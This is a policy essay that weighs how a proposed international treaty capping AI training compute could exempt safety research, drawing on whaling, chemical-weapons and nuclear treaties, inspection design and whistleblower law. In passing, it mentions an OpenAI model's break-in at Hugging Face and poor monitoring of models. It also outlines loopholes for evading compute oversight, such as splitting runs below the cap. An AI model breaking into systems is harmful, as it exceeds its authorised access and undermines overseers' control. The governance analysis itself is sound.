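If the cap stays at 10^22, then after three years anyone could train, without reporting it, a model that would take a run of 2.7 × 10^23 today. A run of that size is well inside the range where the draft requires inspectors' approval. If the cap falls to keep pace, a student who trains a model on one chip for more than about four days will need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. This would affect small safety research groups first, because they do much of their work on models of that size.

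Frequent reviews would limit the drift. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and two other researchers suggest a review as often as every couple of months. At the threefold rate, a cap reviewed yearly allows three times as much by the end of the year, while one reviewed every two months allows only about 20% more by the next review. But researchers would find it hard to plan a year's work around a limit that might change six times.

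The draft allows faster updates than the chemical treaty, whose members took more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning to bring Novichok agents under Schedule 1. The director-general of the draft's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Scher and colleagues also want to slow the decline by restricting research into better training methods. If those restrictions halved the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, then after three years 10^22 FLOP would do what 3.4 × 10^22 does today, and the cap would still be useful. The cap therefore depends on research restrictions that are much harder to verify than the cap itself.

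The draft limits the size of a run but not the number of runs. A laboratory could train a hundred models just below 10^22 FLOP, using almost 10^24 in all, and report none of them. This is less dangerous than the equivalent gap in the chemical treaty, because small batches of nerve agent can be combined into a large one, but small models can't simply be merged into a large model. The danger is that so many experiments might reveal a better training method. The draft closes part of the gap by counting a large-scale search over training settings as a training run. A yearly limit on each organisation's total, like the chemical treaty's limit on what a state may acquire in a year, would close more of it.

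### Place and permission

The single-site rule for Schedule 1 chemicals makes some breaches easy to prove. Some AI proposals would go further and allow only one site in the world. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would develop all models above 10^23 FLOP and study how to align them. Another proposal would assign development above 10^24 FLOP to a multinational consortium.

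A single laboratory would put the most dangerous models in one place, where thieves could find them. Its managers would also decide which safety ideas got tried, and a researcher who disagreed would have nowhere else to do the research. Location also matters less for computing than for chemistry. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Under their draft, each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part of the work.

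Under the draft, governments would keep AI chips apart from other computers in the declared facilities that house large chip clusters, so that inspectors can monitor the chips more easily. Reserving some of these facilities for exempt research would be a modest addition. If a building held only approved safety projects, inspectors who found any other training there would have proof of a breach without having to establish anyone's intent.

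The IWC's scientists could only comment on Japan's plans for research whaling, while CCAMLR's members can refuse permission for a large research catch in Antarctic waters before the ship sails. MIRI's draft resembles the Antarctic fishing rule and shares its drawback, since one government can block good work for unrelated reasons.

Whoever gives permission also needs to know who has to prove what. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti, by contrast, assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, and suggests convincing tests such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. The court in the whaling case asked Japan to explain its choices because only Japan knew how it had made them, and the same reason applies to an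 AI company.

However, a strict burden of proof would be unworkable for safety experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and researchers often propose an experiment because nobody knows how the model will behave. An applicant can still meet the court's more limited demand to show why the work has to be done this way and on this scale.

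### Reports and inspections

Reports helped most where inspectors could check them against something else, such as a laboratory's stock of chemicals. The draft would allow a similar check on computing, because each government would submit a register of its larger chip clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where available. A thousand H100s running for thirty days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, and perhaps 10^24 at the efficiency typical of real training. If the site declared one run of 3 × 10^23, the inspectors could ask what the chips had been used for the rest of the time.

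The answer might be that they were running an existing model for customers, which the draft allows. Inspectors would need a way to tell this from training. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips by slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Better methods of training across slow connections would undermine this check, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

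Before a monitored run, a developer would have to submit code and data that go far beyond what Japan had to submit before a whale hunt. But the article that creates the exception does not require anyone to report the findings afterwards. Without such reports, reviewers would struggle to notice a programme that had continued after answering its question.

The ocean fertilisation framework makes scientists commit to publishing their results. Copying that rule would cause a different problem, because a published training method is available to everyone. A confidential report would be safer, but the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, so an American company that reported a valuable safety technique would be giving it to China. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept openness roughly in proportion to the danger they perceive,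 so both governments would probably have to be very frightened to accept this arrangement.

Inspections of undeclared sites are the weakest point of MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which a government cannot refuse and which go ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against them. But the draft requires every member of its own council to agree to an inspection. With only the United States and China on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers inside secret projects.

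### Insiders as a source of evidence

Defectors revealed far more about the Soviet biological programme than the treaty's procedures did. Scher and colleagues expect insiders to matter for AI as well, partly because people working on a forbidden project may fear what it could produce. They point out that the international nuclear inspection system has no rule protecting informants from their own governments.

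The draft would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith report actual, attempted or planned violations. Governments would have to prevent anyone from firing, threatening or prosecuting them, and offer asylum to them and their families. A confidentiality agreement could not stop a protected report. The draft includes no financial rewards. According to its commentary, rewards might encourage more reports but could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

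California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, while other staff must rely on general whistleblower law. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

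A dispute at OpenAI shows how much it matters whom an insider talks to. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had other reasons to worry about secrecy.

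The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

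Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research. This is consistent with either side's account, since people use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked the company what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right.

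The draft and SB 53 do not clearly protect the conversations in dispute, because neither names independent evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. The draft protects reports to the coalition or a member government, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and certain people inside the company. If Korbak is right, this is a serious gap, because evaluators depend on staff who speak freely. If OpenAI is right, the case shows why a law should not protect every disclosure to outsiders, since details of a model's design could help a competitor or spread a restricted method. An exemption could approve particular evaluators and specify what staff may show them.

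Internal channels are not enough either. According to the Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of its newest models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast. Casar is not a neutral source, since he is co-sponsoring a ban on superintelligence. But if the account is accurate, the company had the evidence it needed and nobody outside could act on it.

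### Penalties

Most of the older treaties offer few responses between asking a question and causing a diplomatic crisis. MIRI's draft includes useful intermediate steps. Its technical body could deny a training run if the developer withheld data, or pause one that produced worrying behaviour. If there were a violation, the Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, make a government give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action to stop the project.

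The council needs consensus for these decisions, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Russia used the same power in CCAMLR to protect the *Palmer*. An automatic penalty would not need consensus. For example, an exemption could lapse whenever a laboratory missed a report or refused an inspector, and resume only when the laboratory had filed the report or admitted the inspector. A rival might provoke a technical breach to stop a project it disliked, so a short period to correct mistakes would be sensible.

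A government that withdrew would lose more than Japan did when it left the whaling convention and kept hunting whales in its own waters. Under the draft, governments outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This would be a strong reason to stay, provided that the members controlled the supply of chips and all continued to withhold them from outsiders.

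### Twenty models for safety research

An invented case shows how the whaling court's test might work for AI. A company has a new training method that it hopes will make models less willing to deceive. It asks for an exemption to train twenty models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each over three years, ten with the method and ten without. After two years, it has trained five models and published two papers. It has also used the method in a commercial coding assistant, where the method improves instruction-following too. The company now asks to renew the exemption for all twenty models.

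The programme would easily pass the first part of the test because the company collects and analyses data systematically. The table covers the factors in the second part, on whether the programme suits its stated aims. The facts are invented and the verdicts are guesses at how a court would see them.

| Factor | What the company did | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less harmful methods | Tried small models first and found that the effect changed with size | Favourable |
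| Overlap with earlier work | Had already trained eight large models to study a similar question | Unfavourable, unless new aims explain the larger number |
| Timing | Waited for the review of the earlier work | Favourable |
| Sample size | Asked for twenty without giving a calculation | Unfavourable |
| Plan compared with results | Trained five, then asked for twenty again | Unfavourable |
| Time frame | Three years, with yearly targets | Favourable |
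| Scientific output | Two papers, covering two of the five models | Weak |
| Cooperation | Let outside evaluators test all five | Favourable |

The sample size would probably decide the case, as it nearly did for Japan. Suppose the older method produces models that deceive in 20% of tests on average, and chance typically moves otherwise identical models 4 percentage points from that average. With ten models in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups (roughly how far chance would move it) is 4 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 1.8 points. If the new method cuts deception by 5 points, the effect is nearly three times the standard error, and the experiment would usually detect it.

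The company trained three models with the method and two without, so its standard error is 4 × √(1/3 + 1/2), or about 3.7 points. A 5-point improvement is less than one and a half times that and could easily be chance. Five models are therefore too few to answer the original question, and the company could have justified twenty by submitting this calculation. But if it had cared only about a 10-point improvement, about eight would have been enough. As with the minke whales, the number depends heavily on a choice the applicant makes, so reviewers need to see the reason for that choice.

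The court did not object to Japan's meat sales in themselves, and by the same reasoning it would not object to the coding assistant in itself. That rule is too lenient for AI. Selling whale meat killed no additional whales, but putting a new method into a product may spread the capability that the ban is meant to contain. An AI exemption would need a separate rule for by-products, perhaps requiring a second approval before a company uses anything from exempt research commercially.

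Approving the models in batches would also help. The company could train six, show reviewers the results and its revised calculation, and then ask for more. Unused permission would lapse, whereas Japan renewed its whale targets unchanged year after year.

### Where the comparison breaks

Comparisons between AI and older technologies have many critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The objections it collects include AI's uses throughout the economy, the difficulty of detecting it, its development largely by companies and its rapid change. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful when the two things differ, because learning that a successful policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence of studying the treaties, but it also means that anyone copying a rule from them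 has to look for the differences first.

Unlike nerve agent, a model can be copied. Inspectors can discover that half a kilogram of nerve agent is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original in place. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their limit by mid-2025. Because developers have released the weights of many of these models, the draft does not try to stop people using them and only limits further training. An exemption that lets a laboratory train a dangerous model therefore has to cover how the laboratory stores the weights and when it deletes them, which the treaties on whales and chemicals did not need to do.

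*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the more hopeful point that, under most plausible rules, anyone who wanted to automate forbidden research would need both a sufficiently capable model and unmonitored chips. A stolen model would be much less useful to a thief without chips to run it on, so controlling chips could limit the damage from a leak, though not undo it.

Findings are even harder to contain than weights. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for restricting AI research. They also mention its best-known test, in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot after similar information had appeared elsewhere. Hatz cites a study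 by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime secrecy would not keep key AI ideas from rivals for long. Unlike whaling, which a country can stop, a discovery about how to train models more cheaply stays with the researchers who made it.

The older treaties also assumed that governments controlled the dangerous work. Japan issued its own permits, and the Soviet government ran Biopreparat. But companies build the most advanced AI, and a government may know less about their projects than their competitors do. The government would have to write the exemption into its own law, as the United States did for the chemical treaty in 1998, and then police companies that pay their researchers far more than it pays its inspectors. A company may also want an exemption to get ahead of a rival in the same country, and a treaty between states does nothing to prevent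 that.

The last difference is how much harm one breach can do. If Japan killed 50 more whales than its research needed, the harm was limited to those whales. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of one superintelligence to a large nuclear war and argue that it must not happen even once. They note that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. In their view, an AI agreement with the same record would have failed.

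If they are right, the number of exempt projects matters as much as the conduct of each one. Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has a 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible breach. With ten projects, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 10%. With fifty, it is about 40%. This is a reason to exempt only a few projects and watch them closely, but safety research may need many groups trying ideas that mostly fail. A drafter could partly meet both needs by leaving small or finished models open to almost everyone and applying the strict rules only to projects that train large new ones. That division would need regular revision, because better methods keep making small models more capable.
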